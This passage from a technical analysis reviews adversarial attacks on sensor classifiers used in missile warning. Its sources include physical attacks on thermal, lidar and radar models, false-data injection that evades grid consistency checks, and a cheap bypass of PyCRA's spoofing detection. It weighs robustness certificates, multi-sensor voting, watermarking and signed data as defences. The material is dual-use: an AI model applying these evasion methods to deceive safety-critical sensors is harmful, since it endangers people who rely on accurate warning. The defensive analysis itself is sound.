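A certificate that covers decoys depends on a model of the data a decoy would produce. Attackers need such models too, because they usually design a disturbance on a computer, and it works only if the real sensor responds as the model predicts. Laboratory attacks therefore test the models as well as the classifiers. There appears to be no published attack on a missile-warning classifier, so the nearest evidence comes from thermal cameras, lidar and radars built for other purposes.

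### Thermal cameras and lidar

A thermal camera forms an image from heat, as a warning satellite does, though at much shorter range. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a program that finds pedestrians in thermal images. With full knowledge of the program, they designed a board of small heat sources for a pedestrian to hold. The program's average precision, a score that penalizes both missed people and false detections, fell by 64 points when they pasted the pattern into digital images and by 34 points when they put a real board in front of a real camera.

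A blank board also lowered the program's score, by 30 points in the digital test and 15 in the real one, because it covers part of the person. The pattern itself therefore accounted for about 34 points of the drop in the digital test but only about 20 in the real one.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so an attacker can deceive it with extra pulses, much as a repeater jammer deceives a radar. Cao, Xiao and colleagues measured what false points they could create in a real lidar, then added similar points to recorded driving data (*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Points designed without knowledge of the classifier did not produce a convincing obstacle, but those designed with it did so about 75 percent of the time.

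In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a laser to make a real lidar lose the reflections from real obstacles. They removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent. The points disappeared before they reached the classifier, so no certificate for the classifier could have restored them.

### Radar

Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, studied a radar with a range of 6 to 10 meters that distinguishes cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams by their echoes. They recorded the echoes outdoors over three months and added interference to the recordings. When perfectly timed, interference that changed each sample by at most 0.002 made the classifier wrong on 87 percent of signals. The success rate fell to 1 percent when the same interference arrived at a random moment.

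They then designed a single pattern to work on most signals, with any timing, and within the radar's own frequency band. It succeeded 84 percent of the time, but at an amplitude of 0.05, which is 25 times the earlier 0.002 and takes 625 times the power (28 dB). A norm certificate ignores this difficulty, just as it ignores a jammer's need to guess a radar's code, so at most 13 percent of the signals could be both correctly labeled and certified at an L-infinity radius of 0.002.

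Other radars produce images, in which software can identify vehicles. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Peng, Peng and colleagues used a physical model of how simple shapes scatter radar waves to simulate adding a few reflecting objects to such images. On average, one reflector fooled the eight networks tested 53.7 percent of the time, two fooled them 77.1 percent of the time, and three 87.2 percent.

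In their defense experiments, training a network to resist ordinary pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against the reflectors, whereas training on simulated reflectors raised its accuracy under attack by more than 40 percent on average. Certified robustness inside a norm ball may therefore give little protection against a physical object.

In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues tested an attack on software that recognizes what kind of jamming a radar is receiving. They simulated ten kinds of jamming and trained nine classifiers, all more than 98 percent accurate. In their scenario, the jammer adds a small perturbation to its own signal so that the radar misidentifies the jamming. The attacker cannot see inside the radar's classifier, so it designs the perturbation on a substitute classifier. Over all 72 pairings of substitute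 and target, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. Transformers were the hardest targets, with success rates of 43 to 53 percent when the substitute was another type of network.

The perturbation changed each value by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but each signal contains 4,000 values, so the perturbation's L2 norm could be as large as 0.05 × √4,000, or about 3.2. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ. It would therefore need a σ of at least 0.83 to cover this attack, which means adding noise nearly as strong as the signal's largest value.

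Xing and colleagues did not transmit any signals. They report that the attack worked under every simulated delay and phase shift they tried, but they ran this test on 256 signals selected because the attack already worked on them. In one example, the jammer's false targets kept their full strength after the radar's processing, while the background noise rose by 5.8 dB. They consider this rise tolerable, but it is nearly a fourfold increase in noise power, and a receiver that monitors its own noise level might detect it. Each perturbation took 0.8 seconds to compute, and they acknowledge that real jamming would need a response within microseconds.

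| Experiment | How the disturbance reached the classifier | Attacker's knowledge of the classifier | Size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, thermal camera | Real heat sources, filmed | Full | Large, in a small area |
| Cao and colleagues (2019), lidar | Points added to recordings, based on tests of a real lidar | Full | A limited number of false points |
| Cao and colleagues (2023), lidar | Real laser | Not needed to remove points | Large |
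| Guesmi and Alouani, short-range radar | Interference added to recorded echoes | Full | Small in L-infinity |
| Peng and colleagues, radar images | Simulated reflections added to real images | Full | Strong, in a small area |
| Xing and colleagues, jamming recognition | Entirely simulated | Input format only | Small in L-infinity |

The two attacks that used small perturbations had the least physical testing. The real heat sources and laser made changes too large for an ordinary norm certificate to cover.

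### Would such attacks work in the field?

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, examined this question for military systems. The team tried to hide a Jeep from a camera drone with printed patterns, giving the attacker full knowledge of the detectors. The patterns reduced detection almost to zero in digital images, but in the desert they interfered with detection only when the drone was low. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the patterns well enough for them to have any effect. The team estimates that a pattern might have to be at least the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances.

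They also argue that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden for long. Even if a pattern worked on 99 percent of video frames, a camera taking 30 frames per second would detect the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but those frames look almost the same. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

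For radar images, the team simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles. The detector's score fell from 57 to 32, but retraining it on images with reflectors restored the score to 56. A defender can retrain only after noticing the attack, which is difficult when the attack is meant to hide something. In missile warning, retraining after the first attack may be too late.

The military's practice of keeping its classifiers secret is only a partial defense. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier reduced its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 percent.

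Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because cruder methods are often cheaper and more effective. When they tested a program that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated attack lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, but reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. Similarly, an adversary with a suitable transmitter could insert noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image and fool people as well as software, so the researchers see no reason for that adversary to use a signal that fools only the software.

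This argument is convincing for finely patterned attacks on warning satellites, because a sensor that records a whole plume as a few pixels could not resolve a pattern on the missile. It is less reassuring about deception in general, because the RAND study left out decoys and attacks that alter data after the sensor, which are two of the four deceptions a warning system faces. On jamming, the study concludes that the older methods are the greater danger.

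### Masks that hide a patch

Many physical disturbances are strong but affect only a small area, so a certificate that limits a disturbance's area can be more useful than one that limits its strength. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, certifies a label against any change inside one patch of limited size, wherever the patch is.

The program covers the image with one opaque mask at a time, in overlapping positions, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. In one dimension, masks that are 10 pixels wide and start every 4 pixels will hide any patch up to 7 pixels wide. For masks of width *M* that start every *s* pixels, the largest patch is

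*P* = *M* − *s* + 1.

If the classifier gives every masked view the same label, the program returns that label. If some views get a different label from the majority, the program adds every possible second mask to each of those views. It accepts a minority label only if the classifier gives that same label to all the double-masked versions of the view. If the patch is still visible in a view, one of the second masks will hide it and restore the correct label, so the program will not accept a wrong label from that view. The proof holds whatever the patch's brightness or pattern, provided the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

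On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9 percent of ordinary images correctly and certified 62.1 percent of them against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a patch can change the image by an L2 distance of about 55, whereas norm certificates reach radii of around 1.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots, where the output is a movement instead of a label. Two masked views rarely produce exactly the same movement, so the program accepts a movement if adding any second mask changes it by no more than a calibrated amount. It certifies a whole task only if every decision in the task passes this test. The certificate guarantees that the robot moves much as it would have with the patch hidden, but not that the task will succeed.

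In simulated patch attacks, one robot model completed 94 percent of its tasks, all with certificates. Another completed 83.5 percent, and 61.75 percent of its tasks were both completed and certified. In a physical test, a real patch reduced a robot arm's success rate from 90 to 40 percent. The defense raised the rate to 60 percent, with 30 percent certified. But there were only ten trials, so 30 percent means three runs, and the true certified rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

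With a grid of 64 masks, a single decision may also require more than 4,000 runs of the network, because the masks form 4,096 ordered pairs. The program saves time by abandoning a mask as soon as it fails one check.

This kind of certificate seems well suited to dazzling because it can cover even a perturbation with an L2 norm of 90, as long as the perturbation stays within the patch. However, the method fails on a small plume even without a laser. One of the masks will hide the plume, leaving what looks like an empty scene. The classifier then has no basis for labeling that view "launch", so it cannot meet the condition of the proof.

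The two-signal limit also applies to patches, so a better classifier would not solve this. If a plume fits inside the allowed patch, an attacker can cover it or paste a copy of it into an empty scene, so a classifier that labels both frames correctly cannot certify either one.

The problem is easier when the defender can locate the disturbance, as when a laser saturates pixels. If the laser dazzles 20 percent of the frame, the program can blank out that part and classify the rest, so no light within the blanked part can affect the label. A plume elsewhere remains visible, and a missile launched behind the glare may later climb out of it. But a "no launch" label would apply only to the other 80 percent of the frame. The guarantee would fail if light scattered inside the telescope and brightened pixels that the program had not blanked.

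### Changes of viewpoint

Norm balls are poorly suited to motion. If a plume that adds 0.9 to one pixel moves to the next, the first pixel loses 0.9 and the second gains 0.9. The scene still shows one missile, but the change has an L2 size of 1.27, more than the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier examples. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes a similar problem with cameras, where a slight change in angle can alter every pixel, and a norm ball large enough to include the new image would be too large to prove anything useful.

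A geometric certificate instead covers a range of positions or angles. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a formula for how each pixel's value changes as the camera moves. The program samples each pixel's curve at several camera positions and fits straight lines above and below it. The curve might cross a line between two samples, so the program uses a limit on the curve's slope to find how far it could cross, then shifts the line outward by that amount.

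For example, suppose a pixel's value can change by at most 2 per degree, and it equals 0.5 at two angles that are 0.1 degrees apart. Between those angles it can rise to 0.6 at most, because it has to return to 0.5. Once the program has reliable lines for every pixel, a verifier checks whether any image whose pixels stay between those lines could receive a different label.

Durand and colleagues tried to certify a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible against camera movement. They could certify only 16 percent of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimeters, and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. The classifier's developers had not trained it for robustness, so these results could probably be improved. For handwritten digits, the certified share was 76 percent for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25 percent for up to 5 degrees, and zero for up to 10.

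Objects in real scenes move in different ways, so Estornell and colleagues divide an image into objects, calculate pixel limits for each object's motion, and combine the results. They tested the method on simple simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole. Engineers might divide a warning image in the same way into drifting clouds and a climbing plume, if they could describe how each looks and moves.

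Durand and colleagues use a formula that assumes a flat scene, an ideal pinhole camera and known lens distortion. The scene does not have to be flat if the camera only rotates, which would suit a satellite whose aim wobbles slightly. However, this wobble is an ordinary source of error, and none of the four deceptions works by turning the satellite. A decoy or warhead can turn in flight, but the geometry of flat images does not describe how its radar echo then changes.

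### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Some disturbances, such as glare inside a telescope, are too complicated to describe with a simple formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed learning them from pairs of images, such as the same room under different lighting. They train a generator that takes an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z* and produces a changed image, *g*(*x*, *z*). The perturbation set contains every image the generator can produce from *x* with the norm of *z* below a limit. A program can then apply randomized smoothing to *z* instead of to the pixels, so that the votes come from realistic changes in lighting.

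A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes another approach, which calculates bounds through the generator and the classifier together. Generators often contain S-shaped functions, which straight lines approximate badly. The verifier starts with rough bounds on these functions and tightens any that cause an apparent failure the real network could not produce. The experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are far simpler than data from a warning sensor.

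To model dazzling, engineers could shine a test laser at a spare sensor and train a generator on the recordings. The numbers in *z* might then represent the position, brightness and spread of the glare. A certificate would cover every form of glare that the generator could produce within the limit on *z*, but not glare from a laser whose light scattered in a way the generator could not reproduce. Estornell and colleagues warn that learned generators may leave out images that the real system could encounter.

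Engineers could check the set against recordings kept out of the training data. If they tested 300 recordings and all fell inside the set, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of similar disturbances fall outside it. But this estimate holds only if future disturbances come from the same source as the recordings, and an adversary would look for a disturbance that does not.

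A generator for decoys would have even less data to learn from, since realistic decoy tests are scarce. If engineers trained it on simulated decoys, the certificate would be only as reliable as the simulator.

### Certificates for combined sensors

Since warning crews compare infrared and radar reports, a certificate for a classifier that uses both would seem useful. In *MMCert* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues certify multi-sensor classifiers when an attacker can change a limited number of readings from each sensor. Each vote uses a small random sample of the readings, so if an attacker changes only a few, most votes will include none of the changed readings.

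Suppose two sensors each supply 10,000 pixels, the attacker changes 10 in each, and every vote uses 100 from each. About 82 percent of the votes then use no altered pixels. The attacker can change only the other 18 percent, so a label that would win more than 68 percent of the vote without the attack keeps its majority.

Random sampling works well when the evidence for a label is spread across the whole input, as in MMCert's experiments on finding the road in images with depth data and recognizing emotions from video and sound. A faint launch is much harder. If a plume covers four pixels out of 10,000, only about 4 percent of the random infrared samples will include any of them, and the rest will look like an empty scene.

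*COMMIT* (2024), by Huang, Chu and colleagues, certifies systems that detect objects by combining a camera with lidar. To cover changes such as rotating or shifting a vehicle, it uses smoothing and a fine grid over the possible changes. In a driving simulator, certified results were up to 48 percent higher for combined sensors than for a single sensor.

That supports the idea that a second sensor can make a decision more robust. But both methods assume a limit on how far an attacker can change the data. A laser that whites out the infrared image, or a jammer that saturates the radar's receiver, would exceed that limit. A guarantee that depends on how many sensors an attacker controls, however badly each is affected, requires a different kind of proof.

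### From the sensor model to the real sensor

A certificate for viewpoints, glare or decoys is a proof about the images that a formula or generator produces. Suppose the model predicts the image *g*(θ) for a disturbance θ, but the real sensor records *g*(θ) + *e*, where *e* is the model's error. If the certificate also covers every perturbation of *g*(θ) up to a radius *r*, it applies to the real sensor as long as

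‖*e*‖ < *r*.

The proof gives the certified radius *r*, but a limit on the model's error *e* has to come from measurements of the sensor. If the model is wrong by 0.005 in each of 10,000 pixels, the L2 norm of *e* is 0.5, almost half of a certified radius of 1.16. If it is wrong by 0.012 in each, the norm is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer applies. The model therefore has to predict every pixel to within about 1 percent of full brightness.

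Even a minor choice in the model can change what a program certifies. When a camera turns, part of its new view lies outside the original image, so the program fills in the missing pixels with values that differ from what a real camera would record. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34 percent of CIFAR-10 images when they filled the gap with black, and 42 percent when they filled it with a reflection of the nearby image.

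The same gap between model and sensor hinders attackers. It made the pattern of heat sources less effective in front of a real camera, and it made the printed patterns useless above 100 feet. But the gap is worse for a defender, whose certificate depends on the model being accurate for every disturbance in the set, including those nobody has tried. An attacker needs the model to be right for only one disturbance, and can test it on a similar sensor until it works.

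Engineers can measure a satellite's sensor thoroughly before launch, but its detectors change with age and radiation, and the sensor cannot return to the laboratory. In orbit, engineers can check it against stars or ground-based lasers, but each check covers only the wavelengths and brightness levels of the source used. Even perfect measurements would not help against a replay attack, because the false data never pass through the sensor.

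## Guarantees from independent sensors and tests of freshness

A certificate for a classifier assumes a limit on how far an attacker can change the data. Another kind of guarantee assumes a limit on how many sensors an attacker can deceive, but allows each deception to be any size. Suppose three sensors measure a missile's altitude as 100, 101 and 900 km, and the last reading is false. The average is 367 km, and the attacker can move it to any value by changing the false reading. The median is 101 km, and no false reading from that sensor can move it outside the range of 100 to 101 km. This protection would hold even if a laser saturated every pixel of one sensor.

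### How many sensors are enough

In the simplest case, each sensor can detect a launch by itself and errs only when an attacker deceives it. If the attacker can deceive at most *q* sensors, at least one of any *q* + 1 reports is correct. If all *q* + 1 reports agree, they are correct, and if they disagree, at least one sensor has been deceived. Resolving a disagreement takes 2*q* + 1 sensors, because at least *q* + 1 correct reports then outvote at most *q* false ones.

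| Independent sensors | Deceived sensors they can reveal | Deceived sensors they can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result for sensors that measure different things. The system's state, such as a target's position and speed, changes according to a known linear equation, and an attacker can add any numbers to the readings of up to *q* sensors. A program can always recover the true state if and only if every possible difference between two states would affect the readings of more than 2*q* sensors over the course of the observations.

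Suppose only 2*q* sensors give different readings in states A and B, and the true state is A. The attacker makes *q* of those sensors give the readings that B would have produced. Half of the 2*q* sensors now fit A, the other half fit B, and the remaining sensors fit both. The same data could have come from state B with an attack on the sensors that fit A, so no program can tell which state is real.

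The condition can fail even when there seem to be enough sensors. Suppose two sensors measure a target's position along a line and a third measures its speed. If two possible targets have the same speed but different positions, only the two position sensors respond to the difference, so the three sensors cannot correct for an attack on even one of them. Replacing the speed sensor with another position sensor solves the problem, because a difference in speed soon becomes a difference in position. But no number of infrared satellites can distinguish an armed missile from an unarmed one with the same exhaust, since none of them responds to the difference.

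Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems can correct attacks on any number of sensors below half the total, which is the maximum possible. "Almost all" is a technical term here that excludes systems with exact zeros in the wrong places, such as a speed sensor that doesn't respond to position at all. Real equipment often has such zeros.

Their best method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the data. Checking every subset is impractical for large systems, but ten sensors have only 1,024. For larger systems, they propose a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies rather than the number of sensors that disagree. With three identical sensors, this method gives the median reading. It can fail when one sensor responds more strongly than the others. Suppose the true value is 0, one of three sensors triples its input, and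 an attacker sets that sensor's reading to 30. An estimate of 0 leaves a discrepancy of 30 in that sensor. An estimate of 10 leaves a discrepancy of 10 in each of the other two, or 20 in total, so the faster method wrongly chooses 10.

The theorem assumes that genuine readings contain no noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues justify the second assumption on the grounds that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. This is plausible for an intruder in a ground station, but less so for a laser operator who can turn from one satellite to another in seconds. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the approach to noisy sensors. Noise lets an attacker hide a small false change within the ordinary errors, so the estimate can no longer be exact.

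### When genuine sensors make mistakes

*Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Marano, Matta and Tong, 2009) studies a large network of imperfect sensors that report to a fusion center. An attacker controls some of the sensors, called "Byzantine" sensors, and can make them report anything. The paper calculates what share of the sensors the attacker must control to make the reports useless.

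For yes-or-no reports, let *V* be a genuine sensor's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. An attacker who knows whether there was a launch can make the reports useless by controlling at least this share of the sensors:

*V* / (1 + *V*).

For example, if genuine sensors detect 90 percent of launches and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time, *V* is 0.8 and the threshold is about 44 percent. In a network of 1,000 sensors, the attacker would control 444 and leave 556 genuine ones. During a launch, about 500 of the genuine sensors report it, and the attacker's sensors report nothing. When there is no launch, about 56 genuine sensors raise a false alarm, and all 444 of the attacker's sensors report a launch. The fusion center receives about 500 launch reports either way. If genuine sensors detect 60 percent of launches and raise a false alarm 40 percent of the time, the attacker needs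 only 17 percent of the network.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, found that results for very large networks do not always hold for small ones. This matters for a warning system with only two or three types of sensor. If an attacker controls a third of a very large network of the better sensors, the fusion center can still find the right answer, because a third is below the 44 percent threshold. With only three sensors, one of them controlled by the attacker, a majority vote is right only when both genuine sensors are right, which happens 81 percent of the time. The vote is therefore wrong 19 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent without an attack. The rule that 2*q* + 1 sensors can outvote *q* false reports guarantees the right answer only if the genuine sensors make no errors.

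### False data that fit together

Engineers often look for false readings by checking whether the readings are consistent. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how an attacker can defeat such checks.

Suppose one meter measures the power entering a junction as 10 units, and two others measure the power leaving on separate lines as 6 and 4. If an attacker changes the first reading to 12, the readings no longer balance and the software detects an error. If the attacker also changes the 6 to 8, the readings balance again, but the software's estimate of the power flows is wrong.

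In general, the meter readings are *Hx* plus noise, where *x* is the state of the grid and the matrix *H* describes how the meters respond to it. An attacker who adds *Hc* to the readings shifts the estimated state by *c*. The difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate stays the same, so a test of that difference cannot detect the attack, however large *c* is. With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always find such a change. The junction has three meters and two unknown flows, so controlling two meters is enough.

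This result agrees with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. To imitate another state undetected, the attacker must control every sensor that responds to the difference between the two states. *False data injection attacks in control systems* extends the analysis to systems that change over time and gives a condition under which false readings can destabilize the system without setting off its failure detector. (A note on the published version acknowledges that one of its proofs is wrong.)

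A missile-warning program can check whether successive detections follow a plausible path. An intruder who can insert detections from a good simulation of a rocket will pass this check, because the false track obeys the same physics as a real one.

### Infrared and radar

Dual phenomenology, the rule that infrared and radar sensors should both confirm an attack, is a guarantee of this kind with two sensor types. A disagreement between the two can reveal that one has been deceived, but not which one. If the infrared satellites report missiles and the radars detect nothing, an adversary may have imitated the heat of a launch or hidden real missiles from the radars.

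How commanders combine the reports determines which deception is easier. If they require both sensor types to confirm an attack, deceiving one type can prevent confirmation of a real attack but cannot create a false one. The reverse is true if they accept either type alone. Requiring both is sensible when the greater danger is retaliation for an attack that never happened.

The number of independent sensors depends on the deception, so adding satellites does not necessarily increase it. Two infrared satellites are independent against a laser that can dazzle only one of them, but not against a decoy rocket, because both detect the same false heat. A metal-coated balloon that matches a warhead in both temperature and radar echo could deceive infrared sensors and radars together.

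Until a radar can detect the missile, the crew has data from only one type of sensor, the satellites, so even one deception may go unnoticed. The Earth's curvature lengthens this period. A missile 3,000 km from a radar along the ground must be about 780 km high before the radar has a line of sight to it, but its engines usually stop at a few hundred kilometers. The satellites may therefore lose sight of the exhaust before the radar detects the missile, and the crew has to compare the path predicted from satellite data with a radar track that begins later.

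Infrared and radar sensors can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example because the missile failed or its path missed the radar's coverage. Even when STRATCOM rates both sensor types green, as little as half of the threat area may have both infrared and radar coverage. The infrared system also detects a great many false events without any attack. A crew that treated every disagreement as evidence of deception would soon stop taking disagreements seriously.

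The United States also has sensors in space that detect nuclear explosions. Hayes describes them as a separate reporting path that can confirm whether someone has used a nuclear weapon. They could settle a disagreement between infrared and radar sensors, but only after the first warhead had exploded. Intelligence reports might arrive earlier, but their accuracy is much harder to express as an error rate.

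### Shared software and communications

The number of sensors matters only if an attacker has to deceive each one separately. Suppose the infrared and radar systems each give a false report in 1 percent of difficult cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 percent of cases. But if a tenth of each system's errors come from a component they share, both are wrong in about 0.11 percent of cases, or 11 times as often. Engineers call this common-cause failure. An attacker will look for the shared component, so even 0.11 percent may be too low.

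Parts of the warning system share components by design. Hayes points out that a data-quality problem or a cyber vulnerability in the infrared satellites and their ground stations could affect theater and strategic warning at once. Two fixed ground sites can run in parallel, one as prime and the other as backup. This protects against a fire at one site, but not against a flaw in software that both sites run or false data that reach both from the same satellite.

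Physical accidents can also disable many systems at once. Hayes cites a general's testimony that two burst water pipes at STRATCOM's old headquarters caused significant outages in December 2010 and January 2011. STRATCOM's instruction provides for sensor crews to pass missile data by voice if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail. Voice reports use an independent means of communication but add no independent evidence, because they describe detections by the same sensors.

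A single classifier that combines infrared and radar data into one label could remove much of the protection that dual phenomenology provides, because an attacker may need to deceive only that classifier. A very large false signal from one sensor could dominate the result, just as the false altitude of 900 km dominated the average. The published certificates for fusion networks do not cover a sensor that the attacker controls completely.

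Fusion software of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit wants could preserve the count by using separate programs to judge the infrared and radar data, and by showing the crew both results beside the fused one. The programs would need different training data and code, since copies of one program would probably share its mistakes. Even then, the radar evidence would be less independent if an infrared alert made the radar software accept weaker echoes.

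### Watermarks against replay

An attacker can use replay to deceive a sensor without knowing how the system works. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and repeated them in a loop during the attack. Ahmed et al. (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*, note that replayed readings from a system in a steady state are statistically identical to genuine ones.

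In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defense now called physical watermarking. A controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings respond to them. A recording of old readings reflects earlier changes, so it does not match the new ones.

Satchidanandan and Kumar analyze a simple system in which each new reading depends on the last reading, the controller's command, the secret signal and natural noise. The controller knows all of these except the noise, so it can subtract the known parts from each reading and check whether the remainder varies as much as the noise should. It then repeats the check without subtracting the secret signal.

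For example, let the natural noise have a variance of 1 and the secret signal a variance of 0.25. An attacker could replay old readings, or simulate new ones with slightly less noise than the real system has:

| Readings | Variance with the secret signal subtracted | Variance with the secret signal left in |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Replayed | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, with a noise variance of 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

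Replayed readings have too much variance after the controller subtracts the current secret signal, because they contain the old signal and lack the new one. Simulated readings pass that check, but they have too little variance when the controller doesn't subtract the secret signal. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that false readings that pass both checks can add only distortion with an average power of zero. The proof covers attackers who control every sensor and know everything about the system except the noise and the secret signal.

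The average in the theorem is over an unlimited time, which is a serious limitation for missile warning. A false launch that lasts five minutes has an average power of zero over an unlimited record, so the theorem does not exclude it. A practical test must decide from a limited number of readings. In the example, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, checking the variance after subtraction would detect about 74 percent of replays from 100 readings and more than 99 percent from 300.

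*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes detectors that directly check whether the remainder is correlated with the secret signal. This check is more sensitive and, in the same example, would detect about 98 percent of replays with 100 readings. However, watermarking disturbs the system. In this example, the secret signal raises the variance of the controlled quantity by 25 percent. A weaker signal would disturb the system less but take longer to reveal an attack.

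In *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli developed watermarks to detect counterfeit readings as well as replayed ones. The watermark must stay secret, however. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* points out that earlier designs assumed the attacker would not use live access to the communication channels. An attacker who intercepts the current commands can calculate how the system should respond and create readings that contain the right watermark. The paper proposes a watermark that is more robust against an attacker who can intercept some of the live commands and readings.

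The original method also depends on a linear model that does not change over time (Rubio-Hernan et al., 2017). *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* found that a more capable attacker could evade the original detector and proposed using several watermarks instead of one. The evidence for this improvement comes from numerical simulations.

All these methods require a controller that can influence what the sensor measures, as when a factory slightly changes a motor's speed and checks the response. A warning center cannot make an enemy missile change course, so it can use these methods only where its own equipment affects the measurement.

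### Challenging a radar

A radar measures echoes of its own signal, so it can test whether an echo matches what it transmitted. The random pulse codes that hinder a repeater jammer also hinder replay, because an old recording of a missile's echo will not match the current code. An intruder who replays raw radar signals would therefore produce almost no output after processing. The test must happen before the data reach any part of the system that the intruder controls. It must also happen before software turns echoes into tracks, because tracks do not retain the code and an old track may look as valid as a new one.

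Shoukry, Martin and colleagues introduced a simpler challenge in *PyCRA* (2015). Their sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Genuine reflections stop too, but an attacker who needs time to notice the silence keeps transmitting, so the sensor receives a signal when there should be none. *Estimation of safe sensor measurements of autonomous system under attack* uses challenges in the same way to detect false data from active sensors, then estimates what the readings should have been. Such estimates could help a car follow another vehicle through a brief attack. They would be less useful for tracking a missile launched after the attack began, because the sensor would have no earlier readings of it.

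Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, showed that an attacker can bypass PyCRA completely. A digital sensor checks its input only at intervals. If it stops transmitting just after one reading and takes the next 100 microseconds later, an attacker who detects the silence and stops within 10 microseconds goes undetected. Shin and colleagues built PyCRA's test into a real medical drop counter, which monitors the flow of an intravenous drip, and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. They concluded that no defense then available against spoofing of active sensors was both effective and general.

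The sensor's challenge also reaches the attacker, who can use it to forge a response. A repeater jammer on a missile has this advantage against an early-warning radar, just as an attacker does against a medical drop counter. The jammer repeats only the pulses it receives, so it stays silent whenever the radar does. If the radar transmits a new code, the jammer can return a copy almost immediately, and that copy is fresh and carries the right code.

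Random pulses can expose old recordings and any jammer that transmits on a fixed schedule, but they cannot prove that the object at the indicated distance is a missile.

### What an infrared satellite can check

An infrared warning satellite is passive, so it has no transmission to vary, and the rocket emits the same heat whatever the satellite does.

A laser on the satellite would not provide a practical challenge. From geosynchronous orbit, even a beam as narrow as the dazzling laser's would be 3.6 km wide at the rocket. A rocket with an area of 10 square meters would intercept only about 1 milliwatt of a 1-kilowatt beam, and the satellite would receive a tiny fraction of the reflected light, far too little to notice beside the hot exhaust. The operators would also have to know where to point the laser before they could check whether a missile was there.

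The satellite can vary its own measurements instead. For example, it could secretly shift its view a few pixels before each frame, to one of 25 positions chosen at random. An old sequence of ten frames would have about one chance in 100 trillion of containing the right shifts. Engineers could also put a small lamp inside the telescope and flash it in a secret pattern. Public descriptions of SBIRS mention neither check.

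Both checks would test whether the frames came recently from the satellite, but not what produced the heat. A decoy rocket would shift with the rest of the scene, as a real missile would. An intruder with access to the live frames could also measure the shift from the coastlines or background stars and add a false plume in the right position. The altered frames would still contain the lamp's flashes, so neither check would reveal the false plume.

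### Signed and time-stamped data

Cryptography is a better defense against an intruder who changes the data on the way to the warning center. The satellite can use a secret key to calculate a short tag from each message and its timestamp. The ground station checks the tag with the same key, or with a matching public key if the satellite uses a digital signature. If the intruder changes either the message or the timestamp, the tag no longer matches. An intruder has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly.

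The time stamp lets the station easily reject an old recording. If the station accepts messages up to five seconds old, an intruder could still repeat one within that period, so the satellite should also number its messages. The station can then reject any message whose number it has already received and notice when a number is missing.

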